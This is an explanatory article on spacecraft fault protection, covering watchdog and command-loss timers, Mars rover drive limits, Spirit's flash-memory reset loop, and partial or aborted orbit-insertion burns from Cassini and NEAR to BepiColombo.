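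More persistence would not have solved this, because the dust stayed in view for hours. A spare tracker didn't help either, because both trackers behaved the same way. The team already had a warning from 14 February, when Rosetta flew within 6 kilometres of the surface and came very close to safe mode. During that flyby, the spacecraft switched to its second tracker, which also had trouble, according to Space Daily's *During a close pass over comet 67P, Rosetta’s star trackers registered hundreds* (2026).

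The gyroscopes exposed the error because dust does not affect them. Where a false trip would have severe consequences, Hogan recommends requiring two physically or functionally different detections to agree before the response starts. However, a mismatch between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. Hogan also attributes most spacecraft failures to common causes, usually errors in specification, design or implementation, and such errors can affect both a unit and its spare.

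Stopping was a reasonable response when Rosetta lost reliable knowledge of its attitude, so it would be unfair to call its safe mode a false alarm, even though Martin and colleagues found no sign that the trackers' optics had deteriorated. But stopping disrupted the mission. The spacecraft turned off its science instruments and ended up about 400 kilometres from the comet. The operators had it out of safe mode by the next day, but it did not get back to 140 kilometres until 8 April, and they gave up close flybys for the time being. ESA quoted the operations manager, Sylvain Lodiot, as describing "a complete replanning of the upcoming flyby trajectories".

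### The watchdog timer

Some triggers do not require deciding which sensor to believe. A watchdog timer counts down and resets the computer unless the software keeps restarting the countdown. Crashed software cannot do this, so the timer triggers a reset regardless of what caused the crash.

On New Horizons, the main computer sends a pulse every second. If the pulses stop for 180 seconds, the fault protection system turns on the spare computer if it is off, puts it in charge and takes other safing actions. New Horizons can wait this long because its spin keeps it steady for much of the cruise, and waiting avoids changing computers over a short interruption. Three minutes would be far too long for Parker Solar Probe near the Sun. A shorter timer catches a crash sooner but is more likely to interrupt a computer that is only busy or already recovering.

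The timer must not fail along with the computer it monitors, so Hogan recommends putting it on a separate circuit board with its own power. The heartbeat signal must also be a meaningful test of the computer's health. Hogan describes a weak test on one spacecraft, whose command and data unit accepted any write to its heartbeat register as a good heartbeat, whatever the value. A short circuit between the unit's data lines could have corrupted the information it passed to the attitude and power software while the heartbeat still looked normal. No other response would have replaced the unit, so a single fault could have left the spacecraft out of control. Sending a known pattern and checking that it arrived intact would have detected the corruption.

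### The command-loss timer

A command-loss timer restarts whenever the spacecraft receives a command from Earth, and triggers a preset response if it runs out. On Cassini, the timer was usually set to several days. Engineers design the response on the assumption that something on board has failed, although a broken ground antenna, radio interference, or a mistaken command that turned off the receiver would also keep commands from getting through.

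According to Morgan, Cassini then entered safe mode, pointed its high-gain antenna at the Sun and waited 15 hours for a command. If none came, it swapped some of its radio equipment and waited another five to seven hours, then tried a further combination. After trying every combination, it switched to its other main computer and started again. The waits gave the ground team time to try each configuration. Only a command from Earth could end the loop. This is JPL's one exception to the rule that responses eventually disable themselves, and it makes sense because a spacecraft that stops trying to restore contact may never regain it.

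The length of the timer depends on how long a healthy spacecraft might go without a command. For example, if a team sends commands every three days and wants to tolerate two missed passes in a row, the longest normal silence is nine days, so ten would be a reasonable setting. A seven-day timer could start swapping healthy radios after two missed passes. With a 30-day timer, a spacecraft with a failed receiver would wait a month before responding. The timer also has to allow for planned silences. During Parker Solar Probe's longest expected communication gaps, a timer set to several days would run out with nothing wrong.

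### Viking and Voyager: what the backstop relies on

Viking Lander 1, which reached Mars in July 1976, had an automatic fallback for lost contact, but JPL still lost the lander. Mudgway (1983) describes what happened in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*. One of the lander's two receivers had failed. The other worked only through the high-gain antenna, which followed a stored program to keep pointing at Earth. In January 1982, engineers added a timer in case the second receiver failed too. If eight scheduled transmissions in a row passed without a command from Earth, a period of 56 to 64 days, the lander would start transmitting by itself.

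On 19 November 1982, controllers sent new instructions for charging the lander's ageing batteries. The next expected transmission never arrived. The team first suspected that low voltage had tripped a protective switch, but soon realised that the new instructions had overwritten the data for pointing the antenna. The antenna was following directions calculated from battery settings and would face Earth only by chance.

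The timer could still turn on the transmitter, but the signal would go wherever the antenna was pointing. The engineers had designed this fallback to handle a broken receiver. It used the same pointing program as normal communication, so one bad upload disabled both.

The recovery effort lasted about four months. Engineers used an old simulation to predict where the antenna would point, and transmitted at 80 kilowatts, which they calculated was enough for a command to be received at the weaker edges of the antenna's reception pattern. Loading each command by hand took two minutes, so they wrote software that could send 30 commands every 20 minutes. They also tried driving the antenna to the end of its travel to realign it. None of this produced a signal. The team also considered that the low-voltage switch had shut down the lander's computer, so the overwritten data may not have been the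 only problem. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that engineers would listen on 5 May, the first date on which the lander's own program might make it transmit, but nobody has heard from the lander since November 1982.

Voyager 2 had a better backstop, one that did not depend on any monitor recognising that something was wrong. On 21 July 2023, a series of planned commands mistakenly turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. At 19.9 billion kilometres, that was enough to stop it from receiving commands or returning data. According to JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023), however, the spacecraft automatically resets its orientation several times a year. The next reset was due on 15 October, 86 days after the mistake, and the mistaken commands had apparently not disabled it.

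The engineers restored contact sooner than that. By 1 August the Deep Space Network had picked up Voyager 2's carrier signal, which was too faint to yield data but showed that the spacecraft was working. The station in Canberra then sent what JPL called an interstellar "shout", a command to turn the antenna back. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the team waited 37 hours to learn the result. On 4 August the spacecraft began returning data again. The October reset was not needed, but because it was scheduled, the mistake would probably have led to 12 weeks of silence at worst rather than the loss of the mission.

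### Stopping a burn to avoid safe mode

Sentinel-1B, an ESA radar satellite, shows how a smaller response can make safe mode unnecessary. A power failure had ended its radar mission in December 2021, and in 2023 its operators were lowering its orbit so that it would eventually burn up in the atmosphere. To do this, they fired together four small thrusters that the satellite had previously used for attitude control after launch and in its last-resort safe mode. The thrusters weakened unevenly, which made the satellite twist during burns. In July 2023 one of its reaction wheels spun too fast while compensating, and the satellite entered safe mode.

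That was safe in most respects, but Sentinel-1B could not manoeuvre in safe mode, even to avoid a collision. Recovery typically took a full working day and at least four people, who had to fit the work into passes of about ten minutes. The team therefore added a response called Stop Burn, which shuts off the thrusters, blocks any further burns in the stored schedule and leaves the satellite in normal operation. Stop Burn has tighter limits than safe mode, whose limits stayed in place in case the new response failed.

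| Measurement during a burn | Stop Burn limit | Safe mode limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction wheel speed | 250 radians a second | 385 radians a second |
| Attitude error on any axis | 0.01 radians (0.6°) | 0.1 radians (5.7°) |
| Error in turning rate on any axis | 0.001 radians a second | 0.01 radians a second |

The first design monitored only tank pressure and wheel speed. In a simulation of the July burn, the wheel limit tripped after 389 seconds and the satellite stayed out of safe mode. But when the engineers simulated a complete failure of one thruster, the attitude error reached the safe mode limit before any wheel reached the new speed limit, so Stop Burn never acted. They added attitude monitors and tried limits at a half, a fifth and a tenth of the safe mode values. Only the limits at a tenth worked, and they still left the attitude limit at about three times the errors seen in normal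 burns. With these limits, the simulated satellite stopped the burn within 24 to 30 seconds and avoided safe mode, whichever single thruster failed. The team did not simulate two thrusters failing together.

The operators uploaded the response in September 2023. It stopped four burns between 12 October and 12 December, after 110 to 236 seconds, each time because of an attitude error about the same axis. One engineer could clean up afterwards in a single pass. Sintes Arroyo and colleagues credit the response with preventing four safe modes, but that number is best read as a maximum. The response triggered at a tenth of the safe mode limit, so it may have stopped some burns that would have finished without trouble. The limits could be this tight because a false trip only meant one unfinished burn and a short pass. The operators later used a very similar response on Sentinel-1C, launched in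 December 2024.

The designers made the new monitors easy to turn off, particularly for thruster burns to avoid a collision. Stopping such a burn halfway could be worse than finishing it with Sentinel-1B pointing slightly wrong.

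## Stopping a planetary rover

Rovers on Mars depend on partial stops like Sentinel-1B's Stop Burn, because driving is risky and nobody can supervise it from Earth. NASA's twin rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004. Maimone, Biesiadecki and colleagues report in *Surface Navigation and Mobility Intelligence on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that operators typically sent one set of commands in the morning and saw the results at the end of the sol, a Martian day of 24 hours 37 minutes.

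The first step is easier for a rover than for an orbiter because once the rover's wheels stop, the ground supports it, and it needs no thrusters or star trackers to keep its attitude. Surviving afterwards is harder. A spacecraft between planets can keep its solar panels pointed at the Sun, but a solar-powered rover loses sunlight every night, just as the cold sets in, so it has to store enough energy by day to last until morning. Neilson (2005), in *Mars exploration rovers surface fault protection*, names this need as an influence on the whole design of the twin rovers' fault protection.

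### Stopping a drive

Maimone and colleagues describe three layers of checks on Spirit and Opportunity. Command limits end a drive that takes too long or runs past a set time of day. Reactive checks stop the rover when a measurement such as tilt or motor current passes its limit. Predictive checks use stereo cameras to find rocks, ditches and steep ground before the wheels reach them. The cameras could not show whether sand would bear the rover's weight, so people on Earth had to judge that.

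Curiosity, a larger rover that landed in August 2012, checks its state eight times a second while driving. At its top speed of 4.2 centimetres a second, it moves about half a centimetre between checks. *Driving Curiosity* (Rankin, Maimone and colleagues, 2020) gives the rover's usual limits.

| Danger | What the rover checks | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tipping over | Tilt of the body | 30°, usually lowered to suit the day's drive |
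| Overstraining the suspension | Angles of its two main kinds of joint | 17° and 7° |
| Digging into sand | Wheel slip | 60% once, or 40% twice in a row |
| Damaging a motor | Electric current | 5.25 amps for driving, 4.5 for steering |
| Hitting an obstacle | Map made from stereo images | No safe next step |

Slip is the hardest of these to measure, because a wheel turns just as well when the rover is going nowhere. Curiosity takes pictures before and after a step of about a metre and works out how far it moved from the shift in the scene. On a straight drive,

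slip = (distance commanded − distance covered) / distance commanded.

If the wheels turn far enough for 1 metre but the rover moves only 35 centimetres, the slip is 65 per cent and the rover stops at once. If it moves 55 centimetres, the slip is 45 per cent, and it stops only if the slip on the next step is also over 40 per cent.

Operators can change these limits for each drive. On sol 2086, Curiosity was climbing with its body tilted 18 degrees when it stopped at 64.8 per cent slip. The team raised the single-reading limit to 90 per cent and tried again the next sol. The rover stopped at 98.7 per cent slip, having made no forward progress.

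In its first seven years Curiosity attempted 738 drives, and 116 of them ended early or never began. Planners had expected 29 of those stops, nearly all because the drive was planned to run until its time limit. Mobility limits accounted for 63 of the 116, most often suspension angle (13) and slip (11). The rover still covered 91.7 per cent of the planned distance, and Rankin and colleagues consider the loss acceptable for the sake of safety. The shortfall probably understates how much the limits restrict driving, since planners chose the routes with them in mind. Even so, a false alarm does little harm, because the usual remedy for a stopped drive, as *Anomaly Recovery and the Mars Exploration Rovers* explains, is to plan a different one for the next day.

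### Keeping the rover still

A rover that has stopped for safety must not set off again just because its next command is another drive. *The Mars Exploration Rover Surface Mobility Flight Software* (Biesiadecki and Maimone, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of error on Spirit and Opportunity. A "goal error" means the rover is safe but did not reach its destination, perhaps because it ran out of time or found no safe path. A "motion error" means something has gone wrong, such as excessive tilt, a motor fault or a robotic arm that has come out of its stowed position. After a motion error, the software blocks all further motion until people on Earth have analysed the problem.

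Curiosity uses the same two error categories, and an error in either makes later drive commands fail without turning a wheel. Driving stays disabled until a command from Earth re-enables it, whether people or AI software planned the route. The block matters most when operators have loaded several days of work at once. On sols 296 and 456, Curiosity did not make its planned drive because a steering motor had stalled the sol before.

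Other checks stop a drive before it starts. Curiosity cannot drive with its arm unstowed, and this rule prevented 14 drives, more than any single mobility limit stopped. Electrical shorts in the rover's plutonium generator prevented another five. The team then set the drive and steering motors to ignore such shorts, presumably after deciding that they posed no danger to a drive.

### Sleep as a safe state

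Many faults are unrelated to driving. Curiosity's fault protection software has more than 1,000 monitors and 39 responses (Benowitz, 2014). In full safe mode, Curiosity abandons its plan, reboots and waits.

A solar-powered rover has to sleep for part of the time it waits for commands. *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, by Reeves and Neilson, explains that the twin rovers Spirit and Opportunity turned off most of their electronics at night, including the computer and the radio receiver. The clock and the board that managed the batteries stayed on. A sleeping rover could not receive commands, so people on Earth had to know when it would next be awake. When power ran low, the fault response cancelled the planned communication sessions, scheduled new ones for 11:00 local solar time and shut the rover down. The rover woke each morning when the current from its solar panels first reached 2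 amps.

*Death-Defying Mars Rovers*, a Space.com article from the 2007 dust storm, quotes the mission's chief scientist, Steve Squyres, as saying that if Opportunity's power ran too low, it would "just sleep all day and all night". The rover would use its power to keep warm and wake briefly each day to listen.

A hypothetical rover shows why sleep matters so much. It uses 50 watts awake and 15 watts asleep, mostly for heaters, and its battery holds 600 watt-hours. A sol lasts about 24.6 hours.

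| Situation | Energy gathered per sol | Energy used per sol | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky, awake 8 hours | 700 Wh | 649 Wh | +51 Wh |
| Clear sky, fallback, awake 1 hour | 700 Wh | 404 Wh | +296 Wh |
| Clear sky, unable to sleep | 700 Wh | 1,230 Wh | −530 Wh |
| Dust storm, fallback, awake 1 hour | 100 Wh | 404 Wh | −304 Wh |

The fallback recharges the battery quickly under a clear sky. If the rover cannot sleep, it drains a full battery in little more than a sol, even with working panels. In the storm, the battery runs out in about two sols although the rover operates correctly.

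Where a solar-powered rover stops also affects how much power it can generate. Biesiadecki and Maimone list too little northward tilt as a motion error for Spirit and Opportunity, presumably because both rovers were south of the Martian equator, where a north-facing slope catches more winter sunlight.

### Spirit: a fault that survived every reset

On 21 January 2004, Spirit's eighteenth sol on Mars, the rover's signal cut out 14 minutes early. Controllers blamed bad weather at the ground station in Canberra. Later that day the rover responded to a command for a "beep", a brief radio signal without data, but the sessions that should have carried data failed. Early on sol 19 an orbiter received only 2 minutes 20 seconds of filler code from the rover. On sol 20 the team finally received enough telemetry to see that Spirit's computer was resetting repeatedly.

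Reeves and Neilson traced the trouble to the software that managed files in Spirit's flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. At every start, this software built a map of the stored files in the computer's working memory, which a reset clears. The map kept a place for every deleted file, so deleting files made room in flash but freed no working memory. Two wrong settings made this flaw dangerous. One let the map grow until it filled all the free working memory. The other silently suspended any task that then asked for more, when the software should have refused the request and carried on.

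On sol 18, a test of a motor in one of the instruments created a large number of new files, and the memory ran out. Spirit reset three times that sol. Probably from early on sol 19, it was caught in a loop:

1. The computer started, and the map of the flash memory filled the working memory.
2. A task tried to create a file, could not get any memory and froze. It still held the lock that lets only one task use the file system at a time.
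3. A health check found the frozen task and called for a reset.
4. The software delayed the reset to give people time to send commands. The delays were 15 minutes, 15 minutes and an hour, and then the pattern repeated.
5. The reset cleared the working memory but left the flash as it was, so the next start went the same way.

Three resets took 90 minutes, which comes to nearly 50 a sol if nothing interrupted the loop. The resets also caused a second fault. After each reset, the software no longer had a record of where the high-gain antenna was pointing. When the next session was due to use that antenna, fault protection registered a radio fault and switched the rover to a much slower command rate. Controllers could not at first explain why Spirit had started responding only to commands sent at the slow rate.

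The loop also kept the rover from shutting down. Before turning off the computer, the shutdown procedure had to stop file system activity, which required a lock held by the frozen task. The procedure had no time limit, so it waited indefinitely. On sol 20 the team commanded a shutdown to save the batteries, then asked for a beep 50 minutes later to check whether it had worked. The beep arrived, so Spirit was still on.

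That night the batteries ran low and triggered the low-power response, but it relied on the same shutdown procedure and also failed. Spirit finally turned off when the battery board's own hardware protection disconnected the batteries from the rest of the rover between 4:28 and 6:15 a.m. local solar time, leaving the clock running. The rover woke with the Sun at 8:57, with the files that had caused the problem still in its flash memory.

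The team had one command that could break the loop, by putting the rover in what the engineers called "crippled mode", in which the software starts without touching the flash memory. The hardware alone processes this command, setting a marker that the software reads as it starts, so the command works even when the software is malfunctioning. Controllers sent it repeatedly on the morning of sol 21. At 11:00 they received a signal at the time set by the low-power response, and eight minutes later they commanded a reset. Spirit started with a small, empty file system in working memory, which left enough room for everything else. At 12:20 controllers commanded the rover to shut down for 24 hours. They then commanded two beeps and received neither, indicating that it had shut down.

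The marker disappeared whenever the electronics lost power, so operators had to send the command again every sol. On sol 27 they deleted many old files left over from the flight to Mars, and Spirit could then start normally. They erased and rebuilt the flash file system on sol 32, and science resumed the next sol.

A reset fixes a fault only if it clears the cause. It would have corrected a bit flipped by radiation in working memory, but Spirit's problem was stored in flash memory, so neither resetting the computer nor cutting its power helped. The computer also alternated between two copies of its software, but this did not help because both copies had the same flaw and read the same files.

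New software in April 2004 cleared the entries for deleted files at each start and made the rovers enter crippled mode automatically after multiple resets. It also limited how long they waited for the file system, and used the rover's alarm clock to force the power off if a shutdown failed. The engineers considered a fixed cap on the map's memory the correct fix, but they left it out because it might have exposed other untested behaviour, and testing it properly would have delayed the rest of the update. Controllers instead agreed to stop all science and engineering activities if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes.

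Data from one of the mission's rehearsals had already shown free memory shrinking, but the team had given that measurement a low priority and nobody analysed it. Reeves and Neilson put most of the blame on a development schedule of only three years.

Curiosity nearly repeated the failure in 2013, six months after landing. Its plutonium generator works day and night but supplies only about 100 watts, so the rover still has to shut down its computers to recharge. *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly* describes how errors in the flash memory hung several software tasks, which kept the main computer from turning off. A watchdog timer should have forced a reboot, but something kept restarting the countdown. The rover could have run out of power in three to six days. On sol 201 the operators switched to the other computer, which had its own flash memory and so was not affected by the errors.

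### Opportunity: no sunlight to save

Opportunity stopped responding on 10 June 2018, according to The Planetary Society's *Mars Exploration Rovers*, after more than 14 years on a mission planned for 90 days. A dust storm had darkened the sky and kept its batteries from recharging. The low-power response could save energy by cancelling activities, keeping the radio off for most of the day and putting the rover to sleep, but it could not increase the power from the solar panels, which were fixed to the deck.

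A rover can sleep through a dust storm if the sky clears before its batteries run out. In 2007, Squyres said the team might leave a sleeping rover alone until pictures from orbit showed the dust thinning. Opportunity survived that year's storm. After a longer loss of power, returning sunlight may not be enough to revive the rover. A contributor to an engineering mailing list, quoted in a post by Lux (2013), explained that a solar rover eventually has no power for its battery heaters, and the batteries then get too cold to charge. NASA declared Opportunity's mission over on 13 February 2019, eight months after the last contact.

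### Perseverance: two faulty radios

Perseverance, like Curiosity, runs on a plutonium generator, so dust does not threaten its power supply. In late 2026 it had trouble with the two UHF radios that send data to orbiters for relay to Earth. Jspace News' *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (2026) gives the details from an update that NASA (2026) published on 19 November.

On 30 October the main radio came on for the day but did not send its heartbeat signal to the rover's computer. After 25 missed heartbeats, or about 100 seconds, fault protection turned the radio off, switched to an identical backup and put the rover into safe mode. After Perseverance left safe mode, engineers found that the backup was transmitting at about half its expected power. They stopped using both radios until they could find the causes.

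That left the rover's direct X-band link to Earth, through its high-gain antenna. This link carries far less data than the relay, so the team paused science and photography to reserve it for diagnostic data. NASA calls the problems at Mars "technical issues" in the title of its update. Jspace News and Rabie (2026), in *Perseverance Rover and Mars Odyssey Glitch Out at the Same Time*, use "safe mode" for the rover's automatic response. The term does not fit the longer halt in science, which people ordered after the rover had left safe mode.

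Both radios were still out of use as of the November update. Wall (2026) reported in *Trouble at Mars* that the team hoped to resume science by the end of the month. On 7 December, David (2026) wrote in *Perseverance Mars Rover* that, according to the maker of a video series, new pictures from the science cameras had begun to appear, but it was not clear whether either radio was working properly again.

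## When stopping is more dangerous than carrying on

A rover that stops halfway through a drive can finish it another day, but a spacecraft arriving at a planet keeps moving whether or not its engine is running. If the engine stops too early, the spacecraft flies past the planet and may never get another chance to enter orbit.

A critical sequence is a series of actions, such as an orbit-insertion burn, that must finish on time to keep the mission from failing or suffering badly. *Cassini mission hinges on Wednesday's engine firing* (Harwood, 2004) lists only three in Cassini's software: the launch towards Venus, the burn to enter orbit around Saturn, and the relay of data from the Huygens probe, which Cassini released to land on Saturn's moon Titan.

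During a critical sequence, JPL requires fault protection to put finishing the event on time ahead of the spacecraft's own safety, which reverses the usual priorities. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it responds to a fault by stopping in a protected state, and fail-operational if it continues the task. A planetary orbiter may be fail-safe for years and switch to fail-operational behavior only for the few hours of a critical sequence.

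### What an unfinished burn does

A spacecraft speeds up as it falls towards a planet. Unless it brakes, it has enough speed to climb away again on the other side. If v is its speed relative to the planet while still far away, and e is the escape speed at the point of closest approach, then conservation of energy gives

speed at closest approach = √(v² + e²)

smallest braking that allows capture = √(v² + e²) − e.

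Take an invented spacecraft that approaches at 3 kilometres a second, where the escape speed is 4.8. It passes the planet at 5.66 kilometres a second and has to lose at least 0.86 to stay. Its planned burn removes 1.2, which would put it in a useful orbit. Treating the burn as a single push at closest approach gives these results:

| Share of burn completed | Speed afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
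| 100% | 4.46 km/s | Planned orbit |
| 80% | 4.70 km/s | Captured, in a much larger orbit |
| 60% | 4.94 km/s | Escapes at 1.2 km/s |
| 0% | 5.66 km/s | Escapes at 3 km/s |

A fault can put a spacecraft into safe mode 60 per cent of the way through the braking burn meant to put it into orbit around a planet. Safe mode may then keep the spacecraft powered, warm and able to receive commands, as designed, while it leaves the planet for good. Trying again a day later is rarely possible, because braking changes the orbit most when the spacecraft is moving fast, close to the planet. Farther out, the same manoeuvre can take more propellant than the spacecraft carries.

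### Four ways to respond

| Response to a fault | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Abort to safe mode | The task can wait, or the fault would destroy the spacecraft | An opportunity may pass for good |
| Mask selected monitors | A false alarm would do more harm than the fault it warns of | A real fault gets no response |
| Switch to spare hardware and continue | A spare exists and there is time to bring it into use | The spare may never have run in flight |
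| Restart the burn automatically | The cause was brief, such as a computer reset | The cause may still be there |

Aborting is the right default for most burns, since a mid-cruise course correction can usually wait a few days. It may also be the only sensible choice if the engine is about to burst.

Masking means telling the fault protection software to ignore a monitor, or to report an alarm without acting on it. JPL generally aims to leave monitors and responses on for the whole mission, because each change could leave them in the wrong state. It makes an exception for critical events, when a false alarm could be disastrous. Like Hogan, JPL also wants two independent detections before some responses, including cancelling a critical sequence.

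LADEE, a small NASA orbiter that reached the Moon on 6 October 2013, relied heavily on masking. It had few spare parts, and its normal safe mode would have turned it away from the direction it needed for the burn to enter lunar orbit. *LADEE Preparations for Contingency Operations for the Lunar Orbit Insertion Maneuver*, by Cannon, Berg and colleagues, reports that the mission could still meet most of its science objectives if the burn started five minutes late. With a 15-minute delay it could meet only the minimum objectives, and a delay of more than 20 minutes would have made the mission unviable.

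The team therefore put most of the automatic responses into a "report only" mode, in which the software warned operators but took no action. The control system normally aborted a burn if the spacecraft pointed more than 10 degrees off target. The team raised that limit to 180 degrees, which in effect removed it. They also disabled the response that closed the valves if a thruster leaked. A real leak could have spun the spacecraft, but they judged a false alarm to be the greater danger.

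The team made one response more drastic for the burn. Normally, if the software that estimates the spacecraft's attitude stopped working, the spacecraft only logged the event. During the burn it would fully reboot instead, because firing the engine in an unknown direction would be useless. A reboot normally led to safe mode, so the team also wrote a temporary start-up script that turned the equipment back on and pointed the spacecraft for the burn. They kept the script in a separate copy of the software and returned to the normal copy afterwards, so that a mistake in the script could not cause trouble months later.

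Operators would have handled the remaining problems. If the engine did not light, or if it cut out, they planned to apply the fixes for all five likely causes without first finding out which one was to blame. Interrupting a good burn would have been a terrible mistake, so they would act only if at least four of five telemetry signals showed a problem. Relying on operators works at the Moon because it is close enough for them to step in. Even so, LADEE came out from behind the Moon only about five minutes before the burn, which left little time for diagnosis. The burn went normally, and the team never used these plans.

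### Cassini and Juno: finishing without help

Nobody on Earth could have helped Cassini in time if its burn at Saturn on 30 June 2004 (US time) had gone wrong. The burn was to last 96 minutes, and the spacecraft's signals took 84 minutes to reach Earth, according to CBS News' *Home Run For Cassini*. News that the engine had lit would arrive with 12 minutes of the burn left, and any reply would reach Cassini 72 minutes after the burn ended.

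The burn had to slow Cassini by 626 metres a second. NASA's *Cassini Saturn Orbit Insertion Timeline* puts capture at 78 minutes into the burn, so the spacecraft needed about four fifths of the burn just to stay at Saturn. An ordinary safe mode would have shut down the engine, and recovery would have taken at least 48 hours. Julie Webster, the lead spacecraft engineer, told reporters that Cassini had only seven hours to finish braking and still enter an orbit, though perhaps not one the team would like.

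Engineers first reduced the number of things that could interrupt the burn. Once the main computer had ordered the burn, the attitude control computer could finish it alone. Webster explained that the team had therefore disabled the monitors on the main computer and the radio, leaving only those that the burn needed, such as checks on pointing and thrust. If one of these found a fault, Cassini would follow a procedure called mark and rollback:

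1. The sequence halts and the engine stops.
2. Fault protection corrects the fault, if it can.
3. The sequence goes back to its last marked point and sends the commands from there again.
4. The burn continues on the second main engine.

The third step is necessary because a fault response may switch equipment off or turn the spacecraft, undoing the preparations for the burn. If the spacecraft then carried on with the next command, it could fire the engine in the wrong direction. Cassini used the second engine because the first needed at least two hours to cool, while the second could be running within about 10 minutes. NASA's timeline allows for a burn that ends 10 minutes late, which matches the time needed for a single engine swap.

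Not every fault would have stopped the sequence. In the general JPL design that Morgan describes, a fault response can run alongside a sequence if neither disturbs the other. If they conflict, a critical sequence, unlike an ordinary one, waits for the response to finish and then continues.

This protection had weaknesses. Cassini had never fired its second engine, and switching to it would have ended the scientific observations planned for the closest approach to Saturn. The added software could also fail. Bob Mitchell, the project manager, said the team had simulated many broken parts on a test system and every test had worked, but he still thought some bugs were inevitable.

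Juno, which arrived at Jupiter in July 2016, had only one main engine, so it could not use Cassini's solution, but it could restart that engine. According to Lakdawalla's *Timeline of Juno Jupiter Orbit Insertion events* (2016), Juno would try to recover from an interruption and resume firing within 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes. The full burn was to last 35 minutes. Juno needed at least 20 minutes to enter orbit and 30 to reach a good orbit for science, so capture required a smaller share of the burn than at Saturn.

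An automatic restart helps if a computer resets or a sensor briefly gives bad readings, but it does little for a cracked nozzle or a blocked fuel line. Juno had no better alternative. Too short a burn would have sent it into deep space with no second chance, according to *July 4* (2018) by Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft. Signals took 48 minutes to reach Earth, so the burn would be over before anyone knew it had begun. Controllers sent the command that started the insertion sequence on 30 June, and from then on the spacecraft was "on autopilot", as mission manager Ed Hirst put it in JPL's *NASA's Juno Spacecraft to Kick into Planned Autopilot* (2016).

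Neither spacecraft needed its backup plan. Cassini entered orbit using its first engine, and SpaceNews reported that Juno's engine shut down within one second of the planned time. Both arrivals are good evidence of careful preparation, but they did not show whether either restart would have worked in flight.

### NEAR: a healthy engine shut down

NASA's NEAR probe began its first large braking burn on 20 December 1998, three weeks before it was due to enter orbit around the asteroid Eros. The main engine lit, and the onboard software shut it down almost at once. A review board concluded in 1999 that nothing was wrong with the engine, and that its normal jolt at ignition had most probably exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration that engineers had set too low.

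The aborted burn should have been a minor problem for NEAR, but the recovery did far more harm. The stored script meant to put the spacecraft in order after an abort was missing a command. Within a minute NEAR began turning incorrectly, and controllers lost contact for 27 hours. The spacecraft fired its thrusters thousands of times and used 29 kilograms of propellant, enough to change its speed by about 96 metres a second. Its solar panels faced away from the Sun so much of the time that the voltage dropped and the data recorder switched off, losing its record of the event. The board found the cause of the abort but could not fully explain why the spacecraft took so long to steady itself.

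NEAR flew past Eros on 23 December. It could try again because its path around the Sun was similar to the asteroid's and it still had just enough propellant. A long burn on 3 January 1999 set up a second approach, and NEAR entered orbit on 14 February 2000, 13 months late.

Masking would have been a good way to handle the first problem, since engineers could have set the spacecraft to ignore sideways acceleration for the few moments when an engine normally shakes. The second problem is easier to overlook. An abort is also a sequence of commands, and it runs when the spacecraft is already in an unusual state, so it needs as much testing as the burn.

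### Akatsuki: an engine that was really failing

Japan's Akatsuki probe reached Venus on 7 December 2010 and began a braking burn planned to last about 12 minutes. The engine stopped after less than three. According to the investigation by JAXA, the Japanese space agency, salt had formed in a valve and blocked the gas that pushes fuel out of its tank. The engine received too little fuel for the amount of oxidiser, ran too hot, and damaged its own nozzle. The uneven thrust turned the spacecraft away from its intended orientation, and the onboard software ended the burn.

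Akatsuki missed its orbit and continued around the Sun. Keeping the engine running probably would not have saved the insertion. In test firings the following September, the damaged engine produced only a small fraction of its normal thrust, and JAXA gave up on it. A longer burn might have badly damaged more than the nozzle. Stopping early also left the spacecraft with most of its propellant, which it later needed.

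The team planned a second attempt using the small thrusters meant for attitude control. They dumped the oxidiser, which only the main engine could use, to lighten the spacecraft, and adjusted its path to meet Venus again. On 7 December 2015, exactly five years after the first attempt, Akatsuki fired four of these thrusters for about 20 minutes and entered orbit. Its first orbits took almost two weeks each instead of the planned 30 hours, but it could still do useful science.

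### BepiColombo: captured in spite of the fault

BepiColombo arrived at Mercury on 21 November 2026 carrying two science orbiters, one from ESA and one from JAXA. Parsonson (2026), in *BepiColombo Enters Orbit Around Mercury Despite “Software Glitch”*, reports that the spacecraft turned into position at 16:51 UTC, which broke contact with Earth as planned. At 18:24, about 635 kilometres above the surface, it fired four thrusters for a planned 37-minute burn.

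When the signal returned, controllers found the spacecraft in safe mode. The burn had stopped after achieving 77 per cent of the planned change in speed. ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge* attributes the early end to a software glitch. At midnight UTC, 5 hours 36 minutes after ignition, flight dynamics manager Frank Budnik confirmed that Mercury had captured the spacecraft. Its orbit takes 75 hours instead of the planned 58, according to Emily B (2026) in *BepiColumbo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn*.

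Cassini needed about four fifths of its burn to be captured, so the same shortfall would have carried it past Saturn unless it managed to restart the burn. BepiColombo survived mainly because it approached so slowly that Mercury's gravity could hold it loosely for a while even without a burn, a technique ESA calls weak stability capture. In the invented example above, cutting the approach speed from 3 kilometres a second to 0.3 reduces the braking needed for capture from 860 metres a second to about 9.

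BepiColombo's own numbers show how small its shortfall was. If the low point of its orbit is 635 kilometres above the surface, Mercury's escape speed there is about 3,785 metres a second. A spacecraft in a 75-hour orbit passes that point at about 3,700, and one in a 58-hour orbit at about 3,684. The shortened burn therefore left BepiColombo roughly 16 metres a second too fast for its planned orbit but 85 metres a second below the speed at which it could escape. (This simplifies matters by treating the burn as a single push at the lowest point.)

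ESA had always intended to lower the orbit with a series of burns over the following weeks and months, and Emily B reports that the team could make up for an error of that size by changing the later burns, without adding any. Tangermann (2026), in *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks*, quotes Budnik as saying that with fewer burns the propellant would run out because of "gravity loss". Small thrusters have to fire for a long time, and a longer burn is less efficient because more of it happens away from the orbit's low point. Several short burns near that point waste less propellant than one long one, and they leave the spacecraft in a usable orbit between burns, so it can stop after any of them.

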